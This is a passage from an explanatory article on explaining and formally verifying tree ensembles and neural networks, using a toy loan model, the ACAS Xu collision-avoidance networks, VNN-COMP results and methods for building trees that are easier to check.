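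The Shapley value of the sum is always the sum of the Shapley values from the two trees, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the formula only adds and subtracts averages. A program can therefore explain each tree separately and add the results, without considering combinations of leaves from different trees.

TreeSHAP, by Lundberg and colleagues, does this. The formula seems to need an average for each of the 2^m sets of features, but within one tree only the features on a path affect whether an input reaches its leaf. TreeSHAP keeps track of all the sets together as it moves down the tree. The work is proportional to

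number of trees × leaves per tree × depth².

For 1,000 trees of 64 leaves and depth 6, TreeSHAP needs about 2.3 million steps to explain one decision, which takes a fraction of a second. Its work grows only in proportion to the number of trees, while a verifier can run for hours on an ensemble that large. The result is exact for the chosen way of averaging. In its usual setting, TreeSHAP weights each branch of a test by the number of training cases that followed it.

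### Why the speed depends on explaining the score

The lender's decision depends on whether the total score is positive, and the trees' separate decisions can't be added together to get it. Explaining why Tree 1 refuses B and why Tree 2 approves B doesn't explain why their summed score leads to a refusal.

One can still define Shapley values for the decision by counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, but computing them exactly is NP-hard for large ensembles. The Shapley values of all features add up to the applicant's own output minus the average output. A fast way to compute them would therefore also give the average, which here is the share of possible applicants who get a loan. An ensemble can be built from a logic puzzle so that this share is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

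The same problem arises when a tool explains a probability, because the curve that turns scores into probabilities isn't a straight line. Tools can either estimate these values from samples, or explain the score instead and leave the reader to assume that the same features explain the decision.

The Shapley values of the score and of the decision can differ in sign. For applicant C, with an income of 3.5 and a debt of 1, the values for the score are +0.56 for income and +3.89 for debt. For the decision, they are −0.06 and +0.61. So income counts in favour of C's score but slightly against C's approval. Yet income has no effect on the approval, because a debt of 1 guarantees the loan at any income.

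### What a Shapley value doesn't guarantee

A feature can have a non-zero Shapley value without appearing in any irreducible reason, as C's income does. The reverse also happens. Marques-Silva gives a regression tree with three features. If the first feature is 1, the output is 0.5, whatever the other two are. If it is 0, the output is 0 in most cases, but 4.5 or 2.25 when the third feature is 1. For an input whose first feature is 1 and third feature is 2, the first feature is the only one that matters, and these are the exact Shapley values:

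| Feature | Part of a reason? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes, sufficient alone | 0 |
| Second | No | −0.0625 |
| Third | No | −0.25 |

The first feature gets zero because its weighted effects in different orders cancel out exactly. Learning it first lowers the average output from 0.81 to 0.5, while learning it after the third feature raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5.

Another example from Marques-Silva is a classifier with four yes-or-no features. For one input, the first three features together determine the decision and the fourth is irrelevant. The fourth feature's Shapley value is 0.17, and each of the others has −0.12. Ranking the features by the size of their Shapley values would put the irrelevant one first.

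Marques-Silva concludes that people shouldn't use Shapley values where trust matters. That seems right if they want to know which facts settled a decision. But the values in his examples correctly measure how far each feature moved the output away from an average. This may be useful to a bank that wants to see which features push its scores up and down across thousands of customers, and TreeSHAP computes it quickly. His examples also average over all possible inputs as if they were equally likely. Weighting the inputs differently would change the values but not the sufficient reasons.

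Applicant B shows how a correct Shapley value can mislead. Both features have a value of −0.28, so the lender's letter might list income and debt as equal reasons for the refusal. B would naturally conclude that an income of $35,000 is too low, but an income of $40,000 or more would have lowered the score from −1 to −2, and an income below $30,000 would have got B the loan. B can't tell from a negative value in which direction the feature would have to change.

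## Are large ensembles easier to verify than neural networks?

A lender that wants proofs about its model could also train a neural network. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) recommended tree models for safety-critical systems because the models' simple structure makes them easier to analyse, but warned that large ensembles could still be hard to verify.

A neural network passes its input through layers of nodes. Each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to the total. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero:

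ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as it is for tree ensembles. If a program fixes which nodes have a positive total input, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which solvers handle quickly. But a network with n nodes has up to 2^n possible combinations of positive and non-positive nodes.

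A neural network can also encode the logic puzzles that made tree ensembles hard to verify. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or c" can become the node ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. With one such node per clause, the sum of the nodes is the number of broken clauses, so it is 0 only for a solution. The network also needs nodes that detect fractions, because setting a, b and c to one third each would make this node 0 without any variable being true. Trees don't need these extra nodes because their test at 0.5 turns every value into true or false.

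A single tree is easier to verify than a neural network even in theory, because one pass over its leaves is enough to check many requirements. Any advantage that ensembles have over networks must come from the kinds of models people train in practice.

### Ten requirements for avoiding collisions

The best evidence comes from ACAS Xu, a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It uses the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first stored a score for every advisory and situation in a table of over 2 gigabytes. Because the table might be too large for certified aircraft hardware, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU nodes, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

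Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks and checked them with their own solver, Reluplex. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later checked the same requirements on boosted trees. Because the original training data wasn't public, they drew 2 million random situations for each network, recorded its advisory in each one, and replaced every example that broke a requirement. They then trained 45 boosted models, each with 200 trees of depth 10, on half of the examples. On the other half, every model matched the recorded advisory more than 95% of the time.

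The table compares the Reluplex results with those of VoTE, the verifier that bounds a sum of trees and splits the region when the bound is too loose. Times are averages per model, and the Reluplex averages leave out unsolved checks.

| Requirement | Networks | Reluplex: time | Boosted models | VoTE: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit (lower is better) | 41 pass, 4 unsolved | 2.7 hours | 45 pass | about 1 s |
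| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 passes, 35 fail | 38 min | 36 pass, 4 fail | about 1 s |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 pass | 11 min | 42 pass | about 1 s |
| 4. The same in another range of situations | 42 pass | 5 min | 42 pass | about 1 s |
| 5. Intruder close, coming from the left: strong right turn | passes | 5 hours | passes | about 1 s |
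| 6. Consistent advice in one region | passes | 50 hours | fails | about 1 s |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | unsolved | – | fails | about 30 s |
| 8. The same after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | fails | 11 hours | passes | 10.6 min |
| 9. Consistent advice in one region | passes | 28 hours | fails | about 1 s |
| 10. Consistent advice in one region | passes | 6 hours | passes | about 1 s |

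Katz and colleagues tested requirement 2 on 36 networks, but the results for the boosted models add up to 40, so one of the tree counts may be a misprint.

Reluplex needed about ten days for the checks it finished. VoTE needed roughly 14 minutes for all of them, on a single processor core.

### Faults that the training data did not contain

The boosted models broke four of the ten requirements, although no training example broke any. Requirements 6 and 9 had held for the original networks, so the trees introduced these two faults while imitating the networks. Each model had a million training examples, but a million points spaced evenly across five dimensions cover only about 16 values per feature. Between the examples, the advice depends on where training happened to put the thresholds. Even a million random test examples can easily miss a fault in a small region.

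The boosted models did better than the networks on requirements 2 and 8, probably because Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had replaced the bad examples. Katz and colleagues report that the failures of requirement 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. So a counterexample can show that a requirement is too strict.

VoTE's speed here owes a lot to the small number of features. Two hundred trees with 1,024 leaves each have about 10^602 combinations of leaves. But these are CatBoost trees, which normally have only ten different tests at this depth, so a model has at most 2,000 different thresholds. Spread over five features, these divide the input space into at most

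401^5 ≈ 10^13

boxes. Scoring every box would take about 24 days at one operation per tree and a billion operations a second. VoTE needed only seconds for most requirements because it can settle many boxes at once. A digit image has 784 features, so this limit wouldn't help there.

### The same networks in 2026

Network verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. Researchers compare them every year in VNN-COMP, a competition that still includes the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

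The first 45 problems in the published run times all have proofs and appear to be requirement 1 on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT, one of the three verifiers, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each, excluding startup time. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 it solved. VoTE takes about one second to check a boosted model, so the trees' speed advantage has shrunk from a factor of several thousand to about two. VoTE's slowest check took over ten minutes, which would have exceeded the competition's time limit.

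This comparison favours the networks in some ways. PyRAT ran on a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a graphics processor, while VoTE used one core. The graphics processor may not matter much for networks this small, since the verifier nnenum solved 183 of the 186 problems without one, though it used 64 virtual cores and gave one wrong answer. Developers of network verifiers have also had years to tune them on these problems, and Ladner and colleagues aim to reduce tuning in future competitions.

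The boosted models are also different functions from the networks. They can pass where the networks fail, and finding a counterexample may be much faster than proving that none exists. They are far larger too. A network has about 13,000 parameters, while a boosted model with 1,024 leaves per tree and a score for each advisory has up to

200 × 1,024 × 5 = 1,024,000

leaf values. At 4 bytes each, 45 such models would need about 184 megabytes, about 60 times as much as the networks. A smaller ensemble might have been accurate enough, but the point of replacing the table was to save memory. An engineer choosing between the two would have to consider this as well as the verification time.

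### Verification time and network size

Bastani and colleagues argued that trees are easier to verify than networks, based on trees that VIPER extracted from game-playing networks. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that this comparison shows little. A general SMT solver verified the trees, while networks need different, specialised software. A difference in verification time could come from the software as easily as from the models.

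Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate large neural networks on control tasks and video games. The policies were weighted sums, trees of 4 to 128 nodes, trees whose tests combine several features, and small ReLU networks. To compare them without human readers, they translated each policy into a plain Python program and measured the program's length in bytes and its running time for one action.

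They then tested how these measures relate to verification. For each task they generated 500 random questions of the form "Is there a situation in this range where the policy takes one of these actions?" For a simulated moon landing, a useful question would be whether the policy ever pushes the lander down when it is already close to the ground. They timed only the questions where the answer was no, which require a proof. Verification time grew exponentially with the size and running time of the networks. They didn't time the trees, because they had objected to comparing different software.

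That caution is reasonable if the question is which kind of model is inherently harder to verify, but a lender who needs a proof by a deadline cares about how long it takes with the best available software for each. The objection matters little for the single trees in this experiment, since a program can check 128 nodes one after another in far less than a second. It matters more for ensembles, which Kohler and colleagues didn't include.

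The exponential growth is also a poor guide to larger networks. The experiment used only tiny networks, from 2×2 to 16×16, while verifiers in the competition handle some networks with millions of parameters. How hard a network is to check also depends on how it was trained and on the size of the region.

### Results from the 2026 competition

The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part, or 94%. The table shows the best result on some of the sets.

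| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | Average time limit | Solved by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 90 s | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| Logic puzzles written as networks | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100 s | 100% |
| Images in 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
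| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 8 min | 80% |
| Images, VGG16 network | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 20 min | 100% |

The number of parameters doesn't determine whether a problem can be solved, since the best verifier solved every problem for the largest network. The verifiers found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 traffic-sign problems but proved none. The control-system problems, which have at most six inputs, are the closest to a lender's global requirements because they cover the whole range of possible states.

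Networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs were among the hardest to verify. For six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and ran out of time on 2,994, about 5%. The competition included 60 problems from these classifiers, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, and the winner solved 38. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver had similar trouble with a tree ensemble trained to resist small changes.

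Ladner and colleagues also added problems that compare two inputs, such as applicants A and B. Katz and colleagues had completed such proofs only on small networks. One new set tests monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks, and four verifiers found a counterexample for each of its 50 problems.

### Steps and slopes

Tree ensembles are easier to bound than networks because their output is constant within each box. Suppose a network scores an income of x, in tens of thousands, as

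ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2).

The score rises from 0 to 2 as the income goes from 0 to 2, then stays at 2. For incomes between 0 and 4, the first node gives 0 to 4 and the second gives 0 to 2, so subtracting the second range from the first puts the score between −2 and 4. For incomes between 2 and 4, the nodes give 2 to 4 and 0 to 2, and the same method still allows any score from 0 to 4. To prove that the score is exactly 2, a verifier has to track how both nodes depend on the income, since x − (x − 2) = 2. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN do this with linear bounds. With trees, once a region lies inside one leaf of every tree, adding up those leaves gives the exact score.

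But a tree's output jumps at its thresholds, as the loan model's does at an income of 3. If a network's score never changes by more than 2 for each $10,000 of income, an applicant with a score of +1 can't be refused after their income changes by less than $5,000. One calculation then covers a whole range of incomes. A tree ensemble has no such limit, so its verifier has to consider every threshold in the region.

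A network's slope also helps a program search for counterexamples, because it shows which small change lowers the score fastest. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, follows the slope and then tries a few standard bounds. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. A tree ensemble's slope is zero inside every box, so it gives no direction to search in.

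Rounding causes more trouble for networks than for tree ensembles. A score from 200 trees takes 200 additions, while an ACAS Xu network multiplies and adds about 13,000 times, and small errors can accumulate. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so one verifier could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it meets the conditions exactly on a fixed reference program. Even so, eight of the 13 entries gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

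Much more engineering has gone into network verifiers than tree verifiers. In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave general solvers four hours for each of eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks. The best answered three, while their own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Since then, many groups have built specialised verifiers that run on graphics processors, and an annual competition helps expose their mistakes. Similar work might improve tree verifiers, and it may no longer take many years. Two developers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It solved 3,108 problems in the main part of the competition without a wrong answer.

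A fair test would require training a network and an ensemble to the same accuracy on the same data, then running the best verifier for each on machines of equal cost. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani noted that no established benchmark allowed such a comparison. VNN-COMP already uses machines of equal cost, but all 30 of its 2026 problem sets use neural networks. A lender could run the test on its own loan data and requirements, using about 20 features instead of the five in ACAS Xu.

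## Can a large ensemble be trained or rebuilt so that it can be checked?

If an ensemble takes too long to verify, a lender can restrict the trees during training, train a small model instead, or convert the finished ensemble into a single tree.

### One curve per feature

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a boosted model in which each tree tests only one feature, so its score is a sum of curves, one per feature. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), the training program cycles through the features repeatedly, each time fitting a small tree on one feature to the model's remaining errors. Each tree changes the score only a little, so the order of the features hardly matters. A model with 20 features may contain thousands of trees, but a reviewer has only 20 curves to look at.

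Both loan trees test income and debt together, but two separate curves can give the same decision as the trees in each of the nine combinations of income and debt ranges.

| Income | Contribution | Debt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | +1 | Below 2 | +2 |
| 3 or more | −1 | From 2 to below 3 | 0 |
| | | 3 or more | −3 |

Applicant A still scores +1 and applicant B still scores −1. But the reviewer can now find the fault without doing any sums, because the income curve drops at $30,000, where a lender would expect it to rise.

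Curves also suit the rule "approve whenever income exceeds debt". An ordinary tree needed 50 leaves to apply this rule correctly to 99% of applicants. A boosted model can make the same decisions with 49 trees of one test each. A reader can view these trees as two step-shaped curves, one rising with income and one falling with debt.

As with any sum of depth-one trees, many exhaustive checks are easy, and so is finding the shortest reason for a decision.

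A model that adds up a separate curve for each feature can't represent effects that depend on each other. Suppose drug A works only for patients with a certain gene and drug B only for patients without it. The model scores each patient by adding one contribution for the drug and one for having or lacking the gene. Adding the scores of the two groups that recover gives the sum of all four possible contributions, and so does adding the scores of the two groups that don't. The two totals are therefore equal, so the model can't give positive scores to both groups that recover and negative scores to both groups that don't.

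EBMs can handle such cases by adding a surface for a chosen pair of features, here a table of drug by gene. Boosted trees of depth two always reduce to such surfaces, because each leaf depends on at most two features. In the loan model, the surface is the table of nine sums. But 20 features form 190 pairs, so a reviewer needs a model that uses only a few of them. Exact checks also become harder when two surfaces share a feature such as income, since each may reach its lowest point at a different income. Mišić's hardness proof used trees with only two tests each.

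A drop in a curve may also be due to chance in the sample. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) gives a way to calculate confidence intervals for an EBM's curves and predictions. The usual approach is to retrain the model on many random resamples of the data and measure how much it changes. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and five features, 95% intervals from 250 resamples contained the true value only 29% of the time. The new method reached 95% and took 3 seconds instead of 26, but its intervals were nearly seven times as wide and its predictions were somewhat less accurate. A reviewer should therefore be slow to decide whether a small dip in an EBM's curve is real.

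### Fixing the direction of an effect

A lender who knows that a higher income should never lower the score can build this into the training. XGBoost and similar programs accept such a monotonic constraint for any feature. XGBoost rejects any test on income that would give the higher-income side a lower output than the other side. Tests further down the tree could still undo this, so XGBoost also keeps every leaf on the lower-income side at or below the midpoint of the two outputs, and every leaf on the higher-income side at or above it.

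In Tree 1 of the loan model, applicants with an income below 3 get −1. Suppose the others would get 0 as a group, so the midpoint is −0.5. When the program then splits the higher-income group by debt, the leaf for a debt below 2 can still output +2. The leaf for a debt of 2 or more would have output −3, but now it can't go below −0.5. If that is too generous to people with high debts, a later tree can test debt alone and subtract 2 points from everyone with a debt of 2 or more.

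This works because two applicants who differ only in income can be separated only by an income test. The tree's output for the applicant with the lower income is then at or below the midpoint, and its output for the other is at or above it. Each tree's output therefore never falls as income rises, and neither does the sum. This holds for every possible applicant and any number of trees, so no verifier is needed.

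Monotonicity constraints on every feature would make the other checks easy too. If a higher income never hurts and a higher debt never helps, the applicant with the lowest income and the highest debt in any given range gets the worst score. To check whether an approval at an income of 5 and a debt of 1 holds if each changes by up to 0.5, the lender only has to score an applicant with an income of 4.5 and a debt of 1.5. To check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for an approval, the lender gives all the other features their worst values and runs the model once. If only some features have constraints, a verifier can fix those at their worst values and search over the rest.

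But the lender has to know the right direction for each feature, and some features have no single direction. The risk of a car accident, for example, falls as a driver ages and later rises again. The method also rules out harmless drops, such as the one in Tree 2 from +2 to +1 at an income of 4, so the model may fit the data less well. And a constrained ensemble of 1,000 trees is as hard to read as an unconstrained one of the same size.

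### Keeping the thresholds apart

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara and colleagues, restricts the trees so that local robustness is fast to check. In a "large-spread" ensemble, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change the lender wants to guard against. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

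The loan model already meets this condition for changes of up to 0.4, or $4,000. The trees test income at 3 and 4 and debt at 2 and 3, so the gaps are 1, which is more than 0.8. An applicant with an income of 2.8 and a debt of 2.8 gets a loan with a score of +1. Changes of up to 0.4 can move each value between 2.4 and 3.2. That range includes Tree 1's income threshold and Tree 2's debt threshold, but not the other two thresholds. Within this range, Tree 1's output therefore depends only on income and Tree 2's only on debt. Their lowest outputs, −3 and −2, can occur together, so the lowest possible score is exactly −5.

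In a large-spread ensemble, changing a feature by up to k can cross thresholds in at most one tree. The lowest outputs of the individual trees under such changes therefore add up to the ensemble's exact lowest output, so a program can examine the trees one by one.

For a forest that takes a majority vote, the program calculates the smallest input change that would make each tree, taken separately, vote wrongly. In a forest of 101 trees, if the 51st smallest of these changes is larger than k, no permitted change can make a majority of the trees vote wrongly. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes.

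*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by the same group, covers boosted models trained with LightGBM, a program similar to XGBoost. The check is fast if each feature's change has its own limit. If the changes share one limit, the check stays NP-hard, but the group gives a method that is fast in practice. The group reports speed-ups of up to a hundred times over existing verifiers on ordinary boosted models.

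The condition is difficult to meet in training because important features appear in many trees, often with the same threshold. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from their ordinary forests violated it. Their program therefore trains a forest with more trees than it needs and picks one tree to start with. It keeps adding the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features, and moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a set number of attempts, it discards the tree. For larger ensembles, they divide the features into groups and train a smaller ensemble on each group.

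The table compares large-spread forests of 101 trees of depth 6 with ordinary forests of the same size. Each feature could change by up to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, except in the spam data, where the limit was 0.0006. The robust share includes only correct decisions.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two handwritten digits | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
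| Two kinds of clothing | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Spam web pages | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The restriction did not raise the error rate on the digits, but on malware it raised it from 2% to 12%. Checking the restricted forest on the digit test set took 129 seconds and 0.03 gigabytes of memory. Silva (the verifier by Ranzato and Zanella) took 14,448 seconds and 64 gigabytes on the ordinary forest, and it left 190 images unsolved.

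These data sets have between 254 and 784 features, and a lender whose data has only 20 could use far fewer trees. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and may change by 0.1, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can test any one feature. With 20 features and five features per tree, the ensemble can have at most 20 trees. The method also doesn't help with global properties, since a large region contains thresholds from many trees.

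### Searching for the best small tree

A lender can also do without the ensemble. Programs such as GOSDT, from Rudin's group, search exactly for the tree she recommends, the one that best balances errors against leaves. The search relies on the fact that the two sides of a test are separate problems. For any group of training cases, the lowest cost is the smaller of

- the number of errors if the group becomes a leaf, and
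- λ + (lowest cost of the left side) + (lowest cost of the right side), for the best possible test,

where λ is the penalty for an extra leaf, counted in errors. With 1,000 past loans and Rudin's penalty of 1%, λ is 10 errors. The program doesn't need to consider dividing a group with ten or fewer errors, because a test costs 10 and can't remove more errors than there are. It also stores each result, since testing income and then debt can lead to the same group of people as testing debt and then income.

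The problem is still NP-complete, so these searches are practical only for shallow trees. In *Literati*, Upadhya and Cohen (2026) compared their program of the same name with several other such programs on 24 data sets, allowing each program an hour per tree. The table shows the average accuracy on the training data.

| Depth | Most leaves | CART | Literati | Literati: proved best | Literati, curved tests | Curved tests: proved best |
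|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 79.6% | 83.6% | 100% | 84.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 82.7% | 87.3% | 98% | 87.9% | 83% |
| 5 | 32 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 88% | 90.5% | 25% |
| 6 | 64 | 87.6% | 92.3% | 37% | 92.7% | 24% |

CART needs depth 6 to fit the data about as well as Literati does at depth 4. A depth-6 tree can have up to 64 leaves, while a depth-4 tree can have up to 16, the size of the diabetes tree. The proofs apply only to the training data and to trees that use the program's candidate thresholds, at most 16 for each group of cases. On new data, after tuning, the gap was smaller, with 87.6% for CART and 90.6% for Literati.

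### Trees with curved tests

The last two columns of the table are for shape generalized trees, which Upadhya and Cohen introduced in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*. Each test in an ordinary tree splits a feature at one threshold, but a test in a shape generalized tree can send several separate ranges of a feature the same way. For example, it can send people under 25 or over 70 to the left and everyone else to the right, which would take an ordinary tree two tests. In one of their examples with two features, an ordinary tree needed six tests and a depth of 4, while a shape generalized tree needed two tests and a depth of 2.

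Their first program, ShapeCART, chooses each test by growing a small tree on each feature alone, which divides the feature's range into bins. It then assigns the bins to the left or right branch, moving one bin at a time to the side that best separates the classes. Literati instead searches for the best whole tree, and adds a penalty for every point at which a test switches between left and right. The trees in the table were allowed up to three switches per test.

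A leaf in such a tree can cover several boxes instead of one, but a program can still check the whole tree in one pass over its leaves. It is less certain that the new tests help a reader. A tree of depth 4 with three switches in every test has up to 45 thresholds, while an ordinary tree of that depth has 15. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that the new tests can be harder to interpret than single thresholds and that studies with readers have yet to be done. The gain in accuracy in the table also looks modest, at about half a percentage point once the search is exact. One advantage is that a possible glitch shows up in a single place, as in a test that sends incomes from 3 to 4 one way and all other incomes the other way.

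### Trees that survive new data

A small tree can pass a review and then change completely when the lender retrains it on more data. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, look for trees that are less likely to do so. They first define a distance between two trees. Each path through a tree gives a range for every feature and an output, and the distance between two paths depends on how much their ranges differ and whether their outputs agree. The distance between the trees is the smallest total that can be reached by pairing up their paths. The order of the tests along a path doesn't change this distance because it doesn't affect the tree's decisions.

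One method of choosing a tree trains a first collection of trees on part of the data and a second on all of it, varying the depth and the random sample each time. It then picks a tree from the second collection that is both accurate and close, on average, to the trees in the first. In a study of tumour patients, standard training produced a tree of depth 4 with five features on half of the data, and a tree of depth 2 with two features on all of it. The method produced two trees with the same tests, except that one threshold had moved by about 7% of the feature's range. A doctor who had approved the old tree would only have to consider that change.

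On six medical data sets, the most stable trees were 38% closer to the earlier trees than the most accurate ones were. They were also easier to review, with an average of 44 nodes instead of 56. However, their AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the most accurate trees. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

### Turning the ensemble into one tree

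Suppose the lender wants to keep the ensemble's decisions exactly as they are. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, by Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, gives a method that finds the smallest single tree with the same decision for every possible input. The smallest tree for the loan model has four leaves:

- If income is below 3, approve when debt is below 3.
- If income is 3 or more, approve when debt is below 2.

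The fault is now obvious, because people with lower incomes are allowed to owe more. The merged tree needed seven boxes because it adds up the scores. The new tree only has to record the decisions, so it can join neighbouring boxes that lead to the same decision.

The program collects all the thresholds in the ensemble, which divide the input space into cells where the decision is constant. It then finds the smallest tree depth needed for each box of cells. If every cell in a box has the same decision, the depth is zero. Otherwise, the program finds the cut that makes the deeper of the two resulting parts as shallow as possible, and adds one to that part's depth. It stores the result for each box and skips cuts that can't improve on the best one so far.

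Vidal and colleagues tried this on random forests of ten trees of depth 3, with continuous features reduced to ten levels. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Data | Leaves in the forest | Exact tree of least depth: leaves | Exact tree with fewest leaves | After pruning: leaves | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
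| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Pulsars | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 | 79.0% | 79.0% |

On the credit data, the smallest single tree that exactly reproduces the forest has 39 leaves, which a patient reviewer could read. On the breast cancer data, a forest of ten trees that fits on a page becomes a single tree with hundreds of leaves. A program can still check that tree in a fraction of a second, and anything it proves about the tree also holds for the forest because the two compute the same function. Finding the reason for a decision also becomes as easy as in any other single tree.

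The conversion takes the most work. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 234 seconds on average, and 23 minutes on the breast cancer data. The time grew exponentially with the number of features. A faster version took 0.28 seconds on average and still reproduced the forest's predictions exactly, but its trees had about 20% more leaves than necessary. Either version is unlikely to shrink an ensemble of 1,000 trees. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) also warns that such trees can grow too large to interpret.

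Many leaves of the exact trees cover regions with no training cases, and some of these regions describe impossible cases, such as pregnant men. The pruned trees in the table leave out tests that separate no training cases, so they are no longer exact copies of the forests, but they predict almost as well.

### Copies that are almost right

Training a new tree on the ensemble's decisions for many inputs also gives a readable tree, and it takes less computation. Breiman and Shang proposed this in 1996, and the diabetes tree that revealed a fault in a random forest was made this way.

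A property proved for a copy may not hold for the original, even if the two nearly always agree. Suppose someone copies the loan model with a tree of one test, which approves everyone with a debt below 2 and refuses everyone else. This copy agrees with the original in eight of the nine combinations of income and debt ranges, all but the one that contains applicant A. A verifier would immediately prove that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal in the copy, because the copy ignores income. In the original, a higher income can turn an approval into a refusal.

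Testing a copy on more random applications can't guarantee that it always matches the ensemble. If the two agree on 10,000 random applications, the lender can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of such applications. For a bank with a million applications a year, that still allows up to about 300 different decisions, any of which could be faulty. To apply a proof about the copy to the original ensemble, the lender would have to prove that the two agree everywhere the proof applies. Vidal and colleagues show that this is NP-hard in general.

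If a verifier finds a counterexample in the copy, the lender can run the same applicant through the original ensemble to see whether it fails too. A proof about the copy is harder to transfer. The lender could also replace the ensemble with the copy, as the VIPER trees replaced the networks they imitated. Proofs about the copy would then apply to the model in use, though the lender would still have to measure how much accuracy it loses.

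### How much accuracy does a small model give up?

Rudin argues that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that doesn't exist for tables of meaningful features. In her best-known example, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score based on far more information. COMPAS isn't a tree ensemble, but other results support her argument. The pruned credit tree, with 16 leaves, matched a forest, though the forest was a weak one of ten trees of depth 3. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites tests from 2023 in which EBMs performed about as well as boosted models such as XGBoost. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) found that EBMs predicted the size of claims significantly better than XGBoost. A classical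 regression model designed using the EBM's curves did about as well as the EBM.

Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) report a case on the other side, also from the COMPAS data, in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*. A well-tuned XGBoost model predicted re-arrest within two years with an accuracy above 68%, while a CART tree of depth 4 stayed below 67%. Their own tree, also of depth 4, stayed below 65%, partly because they trained it to maximise the accuracy of its worst leaf rather than overall accuracy. A gap of one or two points may not matter to a court that already has to accept an error rate of 32%. A bank with 100,000 applications would make 1,000 more mistakes for each point of accuracy lost.

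The accuracy gap between simple models and large ensembles seems to depend on how predictable the outcome is. Re-arrest and loan default depend on much that isn't in the data, so even the best model makes many mistakes and a simple one can come close. Breiman's forests hardly beat single trees at predicting diabetes, but they were far better at recognising letters. The malware data are more like the letters, since ordinary forests got 98% right and just restricting the thresholds lowered accuracy by ten points.

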